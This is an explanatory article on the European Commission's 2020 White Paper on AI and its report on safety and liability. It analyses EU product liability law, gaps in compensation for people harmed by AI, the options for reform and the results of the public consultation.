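# The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and its report on safety and liability

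## EU liability law before 2020 and how the two documents came about

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* is a policy paper on how the European Union should promote AI and limit its risks. The Commission, which is the EU's executive and proposes its laws, published it on 19 February 2020 along with the *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The Report also covers robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection). On liability, it examines whether someone injured by an AI product or service can still get compensation under laws that mostly predate such products.

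Neither document had legal force. In the White Paper, the Commission described policy options and invited governments, companies, researchers and the general public to comment on them. It offered the ideas in the Report "for discussion" as part of the same consultation.

### Three routes to compensation

A person injured in the EU in 2020 had up to three ways to claim from someone with whom they had no contract. One came from EU law and the other two from the law of each member state. None of them had special rules for AI. Commission staff later set the three side by side in an *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), and their comparison comes down to this:

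| | 1985 Directive | National fault-based liability | National strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The producer or importer, sometimes a supplier | Anyone whose wrongful conduct caused the harm | The owner or operator of something risky, such as a car, an aircraft or a nuclear plant |
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals, companies, public bodies | Individuals, companies, public bodies |
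| What the victim must prove | Damage, a defect, and a causal link between them | Damage, fault, and a causal link between them | That the risk materialised, for example that a car was involved in the accident |
| Which damage counts | Death, injury, and damage to private property above EUR 500 | Whatever national law protects, which may include lost profit, lost data and discrimination | Varies, for example harm to life, health and property |
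| How long liability lasts | Ten years after the product entered circulation | Varies | Varies |

The EU route is *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or the 1985 Directive, adopted by the Council of the European Communities. A directive requires member states to write its content into their own law, so the rules are much the same across the EU. This one imposes strict liability, which means the producer pays for damage from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. According to the preamble, only strict liability would fairly share out the risks of modern technological production.

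"Producer" covers the maker of the finished product, the makers of its components and raw materials, a firm that puts its own brand on the goods, and whoever imported them into the EU. If nobody can identify the producer, the supplier counts as the producer unless it names its own source within a reasonable time. "Product" means any movable thing, plus electricity.

The 1985 Directive applies to producers, not to those who use their products to provide a service. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed this in a case where a hospital bed burned a patient during surgery, which the Commission described in its *Report on the Application of the Council Directive* (2018). A member state may still make hospitals strictly liable under its own law.

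A product is defective when it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts look at how the producer presented it, what use one could reasonably expect, and when the producer released it to the market. A product does not become defective just because a better one is released later. The victim has to prove that there was a defect but need not explain it. In one case that the European Commission described, the front brakes of a well-maintained two-year-old motorbike seized and threw the rider off. The court did not ask him to identify an error in design or manufacture. It was enough that expert evidence pointed to a susceptibility in these brakes that other bikes of the type did not share.

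The producer can still avoid liability by proving one of six defences, two of which often come up in arguments about AI. Under the later-defect defence, the producer shows that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Under the development-risk defence, it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at that time. Member states may abolish the development-risk defence, and five had done so at least in part: Finland and Luxembourg for all products, Hungary for pharmaceuticals, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body.

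Victims can claim for damaged property only if they used it mainly for private purposes, and only for damage above EUR 500 (originally 500 ECU, the euro's forerunner). They cannot claim for the defective product itself. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Regardless of what they knew, their right to compensation expires ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless a lawsuit is already under way.

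Fault-based liability covers services as well as products, and the defendant can be a manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker. But the victim normally has to prove that a particular person behaved wrongfully and that this behaviour caused the harm. A few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the harm and the causal link.

National strict liability spares the victim that work, but only for the risks that a legislature has singled out. Motor vehicles are the standard example, and some countries also cover dangerous activities in general. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay for the harm that results.

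### What happens after a car accident

The Report gives the example of a car accident, where all three kinds of claim can be available at once. The victim typically has a strict-liability claim against the owner, a fault-based claim against the driver and, if the car was defective, a claim against the producer under the 1985 Directive.

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it hits a cyclist, breaking her leg and wrecking her EUR 400 bicycle. In most member states the person who registered the car is strictly liable, so she has to prove little more than that the car was involved. The driver may owe her nothing, since a driver whose brakes fail without warning may not be at fault. To claim against the manufacturer under the 1985 Directive, she would have to prove that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused the crash. Even then she could recover for her leg but not for the bicycle,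 which falls below the Directive's threshold for property damage. If the car also dented a courier company's van, the company could not claim under the Directive.

In practice the cyclist would probably sue none of them. EU law requires insurance for the use of every motor vehicle, and victims turn first to the insurer, which pays them. If a defect caused the accident, the insurer can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer. The insurer, rather than the cyclist, therefore has the difficult task of proving what was wrong with a modern car. The same insurance rules applied to self-driving cars.

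Most products have no such arrangement. The 1985 Directive does not require producers to carry insurance, and someone injured by a defective lawnmower may well have to pursue a claim against the manufacturer on their own.

### The 2018 evaluation

For three decades the Commission had little data on how the 1985 Directive worked in practice. It reported on the law at intervals but did not evaluate it until 2016, when it hired the consultancy Technopolis to collect evidence from all 28 countries then in the EU. The Commission published the results on 7 May 2018 in its *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC*.

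The researchers found 798 court claims between 2000 and 2016, with the yearly number rising from 30 to 59. This is very few for a market of some 500 million people. The Commission acknowledged that the count was too low, partly because the main French databases leave out first-instance judgments. Most disputes also ended outside court. Respondents to a public consultation estimated that 46% were settled by direct negotiation and 32% in court, though the consultation drew only 113 online replies.

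Victims won about 60% of the claims (476 of 798). When they lost, it was usually for lack of proof. They failed to prove the defect in 32% of rejected claims, and the link between defect and damage in another 21%. The producers' defences together accounted for about 10% of rejections, and the development-risk defence for only 4%.

The Court of Justice had already eased the burden of proof without shifting it to the producer. In a case against the drug company Sanofi Pasteur, it let national courts accept "serious, specific and consistent" evidence of a defect and its effects where the science was inconclusive. In a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, it ruled that if a production series has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in it as defective without examining each one.

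Member states apply the EUR 500 threshold differently. Some treat it as a minimum for bringing a claim, so a victim with EUR 800 of damage recovers the full amount. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain deduct it, so the same victim recovers EUR 300.

The evaluators found only one case involving digital technology. A man in Bulgaria lost the data on a defective external hard disk and claimed about EUR 800, but his claim failed because he could not prove that the data had been on the disk. The evaluation is therefore decent evidence that proof was the main difficulty in claims over medicines, cars and machinery, but it provides no real evidence about AI. The European Commission conceded that any assessment of new technologies "has to be purely abstract".

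Opinion had nonetheless been divided on whether the law needed adapting for products such as self-learning or internet-connected devices. Of the 48 consumer respondents, 26 said it did, compared with 10 of the 40 producers. Business associations warned against regulating before anyone had documented a real problem, and most member states also wanted evidence first.

In the report that accompanied the evaluation, the Commission concluded that the 1985 Directive "continues to be an adequate tool". It wanted to clarify what "product", "producer", "defect" and "damage" mean, and how the burden of proof works. It did not want to drop the requirement that victims prove their case, and it promised to keep the principle of strict liability intact.

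In its communication of 25 April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the Commission announced a report on the implications of emerging digital technologies for safety and liability law. Two weeks later it said the report was due in mid-2019. It published the Report in February 2020, more than half a year late.

### The expert group's recommendations

Meanwhile, the Commission had sought outside advice from its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which worked in two formations. One brought together governments, industry, consumer organisations and academics to advise on the 1985 Directive. The other, the New Technologies formation, consisted only of independent academics and practitioners and examined liability law as a whole. It wrote *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, published on 21 November 2019.

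The experts thought that national law already gave victims of new technologies basic protection. They worried that someone harmed by an autonomous system might get less compensation than someone harmed in an equivalent way by a person using conventional tools. They saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, since existing people or companies could be held liable for the harm. The experts made 34 findings, and the Commission drew most directly on those about operators, logs and proof when it wrote the Report.

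The experts recommended strict liability for the operator of a technology that runs in non-private spaces and can typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public places. They defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. A technology may have two operators. With a delivery robot, for example, the delivery firm that decides to use it is the "frontend operator", and the company that continuously updates its software and supports it remotely is the "backend operator". If the robot knocks someone down, the experts would place strict liability on whichever operator has more control over the risk. They also thought compulsory insurance was more suitable when the potential harm was more frequent or severe and the operator was less able to pay for it.

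Operators of less dangerous technology would remain under fault-based liability, with duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. If a machine does work that a human assistant would otherwise do, its operator should be liable for it in the same way that an employer is liable for the assistant.

The next recommendation was that producers should have to build in a means of recording how the technology operates, wherever such records are typically essential for finding out what went wrong and the cost is proportionate. If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court should presume the facts it would have been used to prove, and the defendant may then try to rebut the presumption. An operator who has to pay because the producer failed to install logging could recover the money from the producer.

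The experts thought victims should normally still have to prove what caused their harm. But if someone broke a safety rule, including a cybersecurity rule, and the harm was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, the burden of proof should shift to the defendant. This could apply to causation, fault or the existence of a defect. The defendant should also have to disprove fault or a defect where proving it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim. For causation, the experts proposed that courts weigh several factors, including how likely it was that the technology contributed to the harm and how far its workings could be reconstructed afterwards.

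The expert group's most far-reaching recommendations concerned producers. It said a producer should be liable for defects that appear after the product enters circulation, as long as the producer still controls the updates, and should not be able to use the development-risk defence.

Bertolini and Episcopo criticised these proposals in a 2021 article, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. They thought the line between high-risk and low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty, and they questioned the group's preference for rules of evidence over substantive rules. The second objection seems strongest for low-risk applications, where a victim would still have to bring a fault-based claim without knowing in advance whether the judge would find the difficulties of proof "disproportionate" enough to reverse the burden.

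According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told the European Parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 January 2020 that the experts' report was not the Commission's official position and that the Commission did not have one yet.

### The 100-day pledge

Politics probably influenced the date of the two documents more than legal preparation did. As candidate for Commission president in July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen had promised to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She took over on 1 December, so the deadline fell in early March. In early 2020 the legal news service Out-Law was still reporting a commitment to legislate early that year. The Commission kept to the timetable but published a White Paper instead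 of a bill. In it, the Commission recalled her announcement of a "coordinated European approach" and said the paper's purpose was to set out policy options, with any bill to come after the consultation.

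## The gaps the Report found in February 2020

The European Commission wrote in the Report that EU and national liability laws could "in principle" cope with the new technologies. But it worried that several features of AI, in combination, might leave some people without compensation they deserved. AI systems can be complex, hard to understand, connected to other devices and able to act without step-by-step human control. Each of these features makes it harder to show who or what caused an accident.

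The White Paper's test for the law is that people harmed by AI should have the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies. This does not guarantee compensation for every victim, since victims of ordinary products also go uncompensated, often because they cannot prove their case. AI is a problem under this test only if its victims go uncompensated more often.

However, in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, written for a later consultation, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. They accepted that there might be good reasons but wanted lawmakers to state them.

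### The safety findings

Much of the Report is about safety law, which sets the requirements that products must meet. Lawmakers had written a good part of this law before connected products existed. The European Commission found that the law contained no general requirement for products to resist hacking, although the rules for some products, such as medical devices, addressed security. Iceland had reported a children's smartwatch through the EU's alert system for dangerous products, because a stranger could use it to track or contact the child. Germany had reported a car whose radio might let an outsider into the vehicle's control systems.

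Manufacturers assessed a product's risks before selling it, but that assessment could become outdated if the product's behaviour later changed. EU product safety rules did not explicitly deal with faulty data, which might lead a fruit-picking robot to injure someone, or with systems whose decisions nobody can trace. Most product-specific rules had no provisions on stand-alone software, such as an app the user downloads later. The Commission also wanted the law to cover mental health explicitly, for example where a humanoid robot causes lasting stress to an elderly person in care.

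These findings matter for compensation because, on the Commission's reading, a product that breaks mandatory safety rules counts as defective under the 1985 Directive. Suppose the law required manufacturers to isolate a car's radio from its brakes. Someone injured by a hacked car could then prove a defect by showing that the manufacturer broke the rule. Without the rule, she has to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a car to withstand that kind of attack. Koch and colleagues concluded that the more precisely the law defines technical requirements, the less need there is to change the burden of proof.

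### Gaps in the 1985 Directive

The 1985 Directive did not make clear which software counts as a product. The European Commission thought software running a physical product could count as part of it, so a bug could make a car or a lawnmower defective. Software sold on its own was harder to classify, since it might be a service. Someone injured by a faulty app might therefore have no producer to sue, and the app's developer could not tell whether the law treated it as a producer.

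Even for built-in software, Koch and colleagues thought it unclear whether a victim could sue the developer directly, as the maker of a component. They also asked whether a manufacturer is liable for essential software supplied by an independent company, such as a phone app that a smartwatch needs to work. But in the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment, staff wrote that victims could not pursue software producers under the 1985 Directive at all.

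On cybersecurity, the European Commission said it was not entirely clear what level of safety people could expect when an attacker exploits a weakness in a product, or whether the 1985 Directive would provide adequate compensation for the damage. The weakness might have been there from the start or appeared long after the producer put the product into circulation.

That date matters because courts judge a product by its condition when it left the producer. This works for a ladder, but software updates can make a product safer or more dangerous after it is sold. In 2017, during a recall, a smartphone producer sent out an update that cut the dangerous phones' battery capacity to zero so that people would stop using them. The Commission also asked how far a producer should foresee the changes in a self-learning product, and who is liable for changes that someone makes to a product later.

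The Report predicted that producers would use two defences more often as a result. The later-defect defence suits producers who can show that the product worked properly until an update or an attack, while the development-risk defence suits those who argue that nobody could have discovered how the system would behave. The development-risk defence had rarely defeated a claim until then.

Victims who had skipped a safety update might also get less compensation. Courts can reduce compensation when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the harm, and the Commission thought that ignoring an update might count as carelessness. For example, someone who dismisses a robot lawnmower's update notices for months and is then hurt by it could lose part of their claim. A neighbour's child hurt by the same lawnmower should still be able to claim in full, because the child wasn't responsible for updating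 it.

Even if all of this were settled, it would still be unclear what counts as a defect in an autonomous system. *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), a study supported by Google and Vodafone, suggested that courts may need to look at a system's overall failure rate rather than the individual error. For example, a self-driving car might crash less often than human drivers do but occasionally hit something any human would have seen. The car looks defective if a court considers only that crash, but might not if the court considers the car's whole record.

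### Gaps in national law

A victim who claims under national fault-based liability rules has to find a person who did something wrong, and AI can make that person hard to find. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written mostly in 2021, the law professor Christiane Wendehorst gives the example of a smart garden watering system that floods a house. The problem may lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor bought separately, or in weather data from yet another company. The owner of the house may not be able to tell which company to sue.

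Even a victim who has identified the right defendant may not be able to explain what the system did. The European Commission pointed out that machine-learning algorithms can be difficult or impossible to understand, and that the victim may not get to see the algorithm and its data unless the potential defendant cooperates. Analysing them takes experts, whom many victims cannot afford. In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission reported that AI would often more than double what victims pay for legal and technical expertise. For Austria, the estimated increase in lawyers' fees alone ranged from about EUR 6,500 to about EUR 58,000. Legal experts produced these figures by imagining future cases, and the wide range reflects their uncertainty.

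It was also unclear what "fault" means when a system acts autonomously. A machine cannot be negligent in law, so the victim has to blame someone involved with it. According to Buiten and colleagues, an operator's fault would have to be a failure to maintain or supervise the system, and the more autonomous the system is, the less clear it is how much supervision the law requires. They mention a Tesla driver who died in 2018 while playing a game on his phone when he should have been monitoring the car. His carelessness is easy to identify, but it would be much harder to show that the owner of a car designed to need no monitoring had been careless.

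It can also be hard to prove that developers were at fault. Buiten and colleagues describe C-Path, a machine-learning program that found indicators of breast cancer that contradicted the prevailing medical view. Such a program is useful because it finds things its developers did not anticipate. But if C-Path had been wrong and a patient had been harmed, she would have struggled to show that the developers should have foreseen the error.

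In the Report, the Commission also asked what would count as fault in a person who relies on AI. Two years later, Commission staff argued that AI creates no special difficulty when a doctor makes the final decision on a system's advice, because the patient can point to the doctor's decision. This argument seems incomplete, because although the patient knows whom to sue, she still has to prove that the doctor was careless to trust the system, and the law offered little guidance on when such trust is careless.

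The last concern was that the 27 member states would each fill the gaps in their own way. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a claim, so a company running the same robot in ten countries could face ten sets of rules on proof. The European Commission later listed Italy, Malta, Czechia, Poland and Portugal as having AI strategies that mentioned work on liability. Nannini made a similar argument about fragmentation in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, after the Commission gave up its proposal for common rules in 2025.

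But national liability laws already differed for every other technology. The European Commission's in-house board that checks impact assessments asked why AI alone should get common rules (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2022). Buiten and colleagues saw some value in the differences, since they let countries experiment and learn from one another, and doubted the need for a single regime covering all AI.

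### An invented case: the delivery robot

Suppose a parcel company runs delivery robots in a city in 2020. It bought them two years earlier from a manufacturer that still updates their software over the internet. One night the manufacturer installs an update with a new vision system licensed from another firm. The next morning a robot fails to stop for a pedestrian and breaks her wrist.

She might first claim against the manufacturer under the 1985 Directive. Her injury is covered, and she does not have to explain the error. A robot that drives into a person in plain view is probably less safe than the public is entitled to expect. But the manufacturer has two years of logs in which the robots always stopped for pedestrians, and it uses them to argue that the update introduced the defect, long after the manufacturer put the robot into circulation.

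Her best answer is that the update was itself a product, which the manufacturer put into circulation that night. But the court might not accept that software sent over the internet is a product. She would face the same question if she sued the firm that made the vision system. If she won that point, the firm could still try the development-risk defence and argue that nobody could have discovered how its system would react to, say, a reflective coat in low sun. Showing that its own engineers had missed the problem would not be enough.

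Fault-based liability lets her sue anyone who behaved carelessly. The parcel company will say that it accepted the update as the manufacturer instructed and had an employee watching the robots remotely. To show that the manufacturer tested the update badly, she needs test records that only the manufacturer has. She must also prove causation. In 2022, Commission staff worked through a similar example, in which a street-cleaning robot hits a colourful baby stroller parked in front of a similarly patterned advertisement. The possible causes they listed were a perception error, an update that someone failed to supply or install, poor remote supervision, and sabotage of the sensors. An expert with access to the logs might rule out some of these, but the staff thought it would probably be impossible to trace the collision clearly to any specific input.

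Whether the pedestrian can rely on strict liability depends on the country. French law makes people liable for objects in their keeping, which Wendehorst describes as close to strict liability for all objects, though case law often narrows such rules. The pedestrian might therefore have a fairly simple claim against the parcel company in France. In a country that reserves strict liability for listed risks such as motor vehicles, she has a strict liability claim only if the robot counts as one of those risks.

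If a delivery van had hit her, she would have had a strict-liability claim in most member states and an insurer to pay it. If a courier on a bicycle had hit her, she would usually have had to prove that the courier was careless, but a witness could have described what he did. The robot's victim is clearly worse off than the van's victim and probably worse off than the cyclist's. The Commission's test does not specify which victim she should be compared with. Giving her the same protection as the van's victim would mean strict liability, whereas giving her the same protection as the cyclist's victim might take no more than help with the evidence.

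### Were the gaps real or only predicted?

The Report's liability chapter cites no court case in which a victim of AI had failed to get compensation. In 2022 the Commission acknowledged that there were still no court cases in which the problems had materialised. It knew of few documented cases of harm and said it could not quantify the scale of the problem. In a draft annexed to the Scrutiny Board's opinion, it also admitted that it had no statistics on damage caused by the AI products in question or on how often claims succeeded.

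The Commission's consultants estimated the part of the EU's AI market affected by legal uncertainty and fragmentation at EUR 1.7 billion to EUR 5 billion in 2021. They multiplied estimates of the market's size by the share of each sector they thought was affected, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses. Respondents to a public consultation for the impact assessment were also making predictions, and 74% of them agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Among business respondents, 41% agreed and 28% disagreed, even though businesses would often be the defendants.

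A footnote in the Report weakens what the Report said about self-learning products. The European Commission conceded there that AI systems normally stop learning once their training ends, especially in healthcare. For the time being, autonomous behaviour did not mean that products were doing things their developers had not foreseen. A year later, Buiten and colleagues wrote that highly autonomous applications were "still very rare".

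The European Commission replied that the rules had to change "in advance". Most of the systems that would cause difficulty were not yet on the market, and it thought people would be slower to accept them if they doubted anyone would pay for an accident. A behavioural study it had commissioned found that people who expected compensation to be less likely were also less willing to use AI products. This correlation does not show that doubts about compensation caused the reluctance. Koch and colleagues questioned whether making it easier to sue is the right way to build confidence, since it may seem an odd way to promote a technology that is supposed to reduce accidents.

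The argument continued into 2025, when the European Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the Commission's proposal on AI liability. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the committee objected to the lack of market data and to the hypothetical scenarios in the impact assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the bill's progress, the committee considered the proposal "premature and unnecessary".

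The objection has less force against the gaps in the 1985 Directive. The Directive makes liability depend on a product's condition on the day it leaves the producer, which fits badly with products that producers keep updating. This mismatch is clear without accident statistics. Updates were already common in 2020, and they cause the problem whether or not a system keeps learning by itself.

The objection is stronger against the concerns about proof, which depend on what judges would do. Courts had already eased the burden of proof for people harmed by vaccines and pacemakers, and the Commission acknowledged in the Report that national laws had ways of helping victims in similar situations. Courts might have done the same for victims of AI. But the lack of failed lawsuits is weak evidence that existing law served victims well, since someone who cannot identify a defendant or pay an expert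 will probably never sue.

In the White Paper, the Commission said that any changes to the law should be limited to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". The problem with updates seems to meet that standard, but the problem with proof was at best one that could reasonably be expected to arise.

### Harm that is not physical

Other critics thought the Commission had considered too few kinds of harm. Koch and colleagues complained that the debate on AI liability had "almost exclusively" concerned traditional risks such as personal injury and property damage. They said it had largely left out discrimination, manipulation and exploitation, for example by a recruitment system biased against some applicants.

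Wendehorst, who also worked on that response, went further in her own chapter and called the existing liability schemes "entirely inadequate" for such harm. If a recruitment system rejects a woman because it favours men, the 1985 Directive does not help her, since she has no injury and no damaged property. Strict liability is almost always limited to physical risks. For a fault-based claim, she would have to show that someone was careless, but the employer may have had no reason to suspect the system, and it may be almost impossible to prove what went wrong at the developer.

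EU discrimination law does entitle her to compensation, and if she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Data protection law also entitles people to compensation when someone breaks its rules. Outside these areas and the law on unfair commercial practices, Wendehorst found few general rules that could support a claim. If an AI system manipulates people into buying overpriced goods, they lose only money, and most legal systems compensate purely financial loss outside a contract only if there is a further element, such as fraud.

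The White Paper listed loss of privacy and discrimination in access to employment among the dangers of AI, and it proposed always treating recruitment systems as high-risk. But the Report discussed compensation using the examples of cars, drones, lawnmowers and surgery robots, and it did not examine how a rejected job applicant would bring a claim.

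## The options floated and what respondents said, February to November 2020

The European Commission suggested two groups of remedies for the gaps. The first would change the 1985 Directive and so affect producers. The second would change national law, mostly for people and companies that operate AI systems. The Commission drafted no legal text for either group and did not commit to any of the remedies.

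### Options for producers

In the Report, the European Commission suggested clarifying what counts as a product, so that compensation is "always available" when software or another digital feature makes a product defective. This could mean only that a carmaker pays if bad software makes its car dangerous, or it could mean that the software is itself a product and its developer can be sued too. The Commission probably intended at least part of the second meaning, since it said the change would help developers work out whether the law treats them as producers.

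It also proposed to revisit "putting into circulation", the moment at which courts judge a product, because products now change after they are sold. Any change was to be made in step with safety law, under which a software update that substantially modifies a product may turn it into a new product, and someone then has to check again that it meets the rules. If liability law followed the same logic, the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot could ask the court to judge the robot as it was after the overnight update, and two years of clean logs would no longer help the manufacturer much.

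Under this solution, a small security fix might not count as a substantial modification even if it caused an accident. And if every major update restarted the ten-year limit on claims, producers could remain liable for very old machines. The Commission did not discuss that limit in the Report.

The Commission was more tentative about proof, writing that there "may" be reasons to help victims prove their claims under the 1985 Directive. The Directive leaves it to national law to decide what evidence is enough and how to establish causation. Since a product that breaks mandatory safety rules already counts as defective, such help would matter most for proving causation and for proving defects that break no specific rule.

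The Commission did not propose to restrict the development-risk defence, although the expert group had recommended doing so.

### Options for national law

The Commission was more specific about national law, and here it said outright that it was "seeking views".

The Commission asked whether strict liability was needed for AI applications with a "specific risk profile", meaning systems that can seriously harm life, health or property and that expose the public at large to the danger. Its examples were driverless vehicles, drones, delivery robots, and services that direct traffic or manage electricity distribution. The model was national strict liability for cars and similar risks. The Commission did not say who should be liable, only that the choice could affect how quickly people develop and adopt AI and would need careful assessment.

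Strict liability does little for victims if the liable person cannot pay, so the Commission also asked about an obligation to take out "available" insurance, on the model of motor insurance. Without the word "available", the law could require cover that no insurer sells, which would in effect ban the technology.

For all other AI, which the Commission expected to be the large majority, it was considering changes to the burden of proof on fault and causation, and mentioned both "alleviating" and "reversing" it. Under an alleviated burden, the victim still has to prove her case, but with less evidence, while under a reversed burden she wins unless the defendant proves that it was not at fault or did not cause the harm.

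The Commission took from the expert group two possible triggers for shifting the burden of proof: a breach of a safety duty, and a failure to log the relevant data or share it with the victim. For example, if a gardening company had switched off the logging on its robot lawnmower and the mower ran over a visitor's foot, the court might presume that the company had been careless and leave it to prove otherwise.

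The logging trigger was harder to fit with the rest of the White Paper. The Commission proposed record-keeping duties only for "high-risk" AI, whereas the easier burden of proof was meant mainly for less dangerous systems. According to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, the records would cover the training data, how developers built and tested the system, and how it was supposed to function. Even for high-risk systems, then, they would not show what a lawnmower's sensors detected on the afternoon of the accident. The Commission would have needed either a separate duty to log a system's operation or a rule that penalises missing logs even when nobody had to keep them.

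### "High-risk" and "specific risk profile"

The two documents sort AI by risk in different ways, but their categories are easy to confuse because the wording is similar. The White Paper's "high-risk" category determined who would face new regulation, such as requirements on training data and human oversight, while the Report's "specific risk profile" determined who might face strict liability after an accident.

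The European Commission's White Paper classed an AI application as high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to be used in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and in a way that was likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment system meets the first condition but normally not the second, since a scheduling error rarely endangers anyone. The White Paper made exceptions for some uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), which would count as high-risk in any sector.

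The table applies both sets of criteria to some examples. The Commission classified only the recruitment system as high-risk and only the delivery robot as having a specific risk profile, so the other entries are inferences.

| AI application | High-risk, so subject to new regulation? | Specific risk profile, so possibly strict liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot on a public pavement | Probably | Yes |
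| Surgery robot | Probably | Probably not, since it endangers patients rather than the public at large |
| Recruitment system | Yes | No, since it poses no physical danger |
| Robot lawnmower in a private garden | Probably not | Probably not |

A surgery robot might therefore have been heavily regulated without giving an injured patient a strict-liability claim against the hospital, unless national law already provided one. Without such a claim, the patient would have had to rely on the 1985 Directive or on an easier burden of proof.

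Of the 408 position papers that Renda and colleagues analysed, at least 74 described the definition of "high-risk" as unclear or in need of improvement, and at least 19 described the two-part approach as inadequate. Many respondents objected to having only two risk categories, and at least six preferred the five levels proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body.

These comments were about regulation, but the same objection applies to the liability options, perhaps with more force. Regulation can add a few more duties at each level, whereas a claim for compensation usually succeeds or fails. A victim whose case falls just inside the "specific risk profile" would have to prove little more than the accident, while one whose case falls just outside it would still be arguing about fault.

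### What the questionnaire asked

The public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, two weeks longer than first planned, and anyone in the world could take part. The Commission received 1,215 completed questionnaires. Of these, 406 came from individual citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. The civil society group included 129 non-governmental organisations and 22 trade unions but only nine consumer organisations, the groups most likely to represent injured buyers.

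The European Commission's questionnaire, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, ended with two optional questions on liability. One was whether the 1985 Directive "should be amended to better cover the risks engendered by certain AI applications", to which respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "no opinion".

The other question was whether national liability rules "should be adapted for the operation of AI" to achieve "proper compensation for damage and a fair allocation of liability". Respondents could answer "yes, for all AI applications", "yes, for specific AI applications", "no" or "no opinion". Those who chose specific applications could name them. Each question also had a 500-character comment box.

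Neither question mentioned strict liability, insurance or the burden of proof, the three matters on which the Commission had sought views in the Report. Respondents could comment on them in the box or upload a separate paper, but anyone who saw only the questionnaire would not have known they were under discussion.

The wording also made it fairly easy to say yes. Few people oppose "proper compensation" or a "fair allocation of liability", and the question left out what a change might cost and who would pay for it.

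### The results

The Commission published a first summary in July 2020 and its final report in November. Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission*, a news item for the law journal eucrim, that 60.7% of respondents wanted to revise the 1985 Directive to cover the risks of certain AI applications, and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI. Another 16% wanted to adapt those rules only for specific AI applications, so 63% favoured some change to national law.

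In a list of concerns about AI, 68% of respondents considered it important that AI might make it harder for people it harmed to get compensation, well below the 90% who worried about breaches of fundamental rights. And 91% rated "clear liability and safety rules" as important.

The last figure is the highest but the least informative, because it combines liability with safety and concerns the clarity of the rules rather than who should pay. A manufacturer that wanted the Commission to confirm the existing rules and a consumer group that wanted to replace them could both rate clear rules as very important. The questionnaire also presented the item as one of the White Paper's proposed requirements for regulated AI, alongside training data, record-keeping and human oversight. This was an odd grouping, since clear liability rules have to come from lawmakers, while the other requirements can be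 imposed on developers.

Most respondents supported changing the 1985 Directive because they thought it did not cover AI well enough, but they may have wanted different changes. A software company might have said yes because it wanted the law to make clear whether it was a producer, while an injured person's lawyer might have wanted the company to count as one. Some of the 39% who did not say yes may have chosen "no opinion" rather than opposed the change.

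The result for national law is similarly ambiguous. The Commission's plan would have affected all AI, with strict liability for a few systems and possibly an easier burden of proof for the rest. Respondents who agreed with that plan could reasonably have chosen "all AI applications", but so could those who wanted strict liability for every AI system. The 47% who chose that answer therefore cannot be taken as support for either position.

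The respondents chose to take part, and each percentage covers only those who answered that question, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Renda and colleagues also noticed partly coordinated answers from non-governmental organisations, though on how to check AI systems, not on liability. The results are reasonable evidence that interest in reform went beyond a few specialists, but they gave the Commission almost no guidance on which reform to choose.

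### Arguments in the position papers

Respondents also submitted more than 450 position papers. Renda and colleagues had analysts read 408 of them and note up to three main points from each. Their counts are minimums, because a paper that raised liability as its fourth point would not be counted under liability.

Only 52 of the 408 papers made liability one of their main points, while 74 criticised the definition of high-risk. Most respondents who wrote a paper seem to have cared more about which rules they would have to follow than about who would pay after an accident.

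Eight papers described the existing liability rules as sufficient, at least seven of them from business associations and large companies. At least six expressed scepticism about strict liability, at least five of them from the same groups. Renda and colleagues found almost no one outside these groups who shared either view. "Many more" papers, from all types of respondent, supported a risk-based approach to liability in which parties other than the producer could also be liable. Consumer representatives wanted to reverse the burden of proof.

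Some business groups were open to regulation. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020), for example, welcomed the White Paper and proposed its own regulatory framework.

**Strict liability and innovation.** Sceptics argued that strict liability would discourage investment and innovation, and that codes of conduct or guidance would work better. In the Report, however, the Commission had argued that uncertainty over liability could itself deter investors and raise the cost of insurance, especially for smaller firms. Both effects are plausible, because strict liability makes it clearer who will pay but also makes operators pay for accidents in which nobody could have proved fault.

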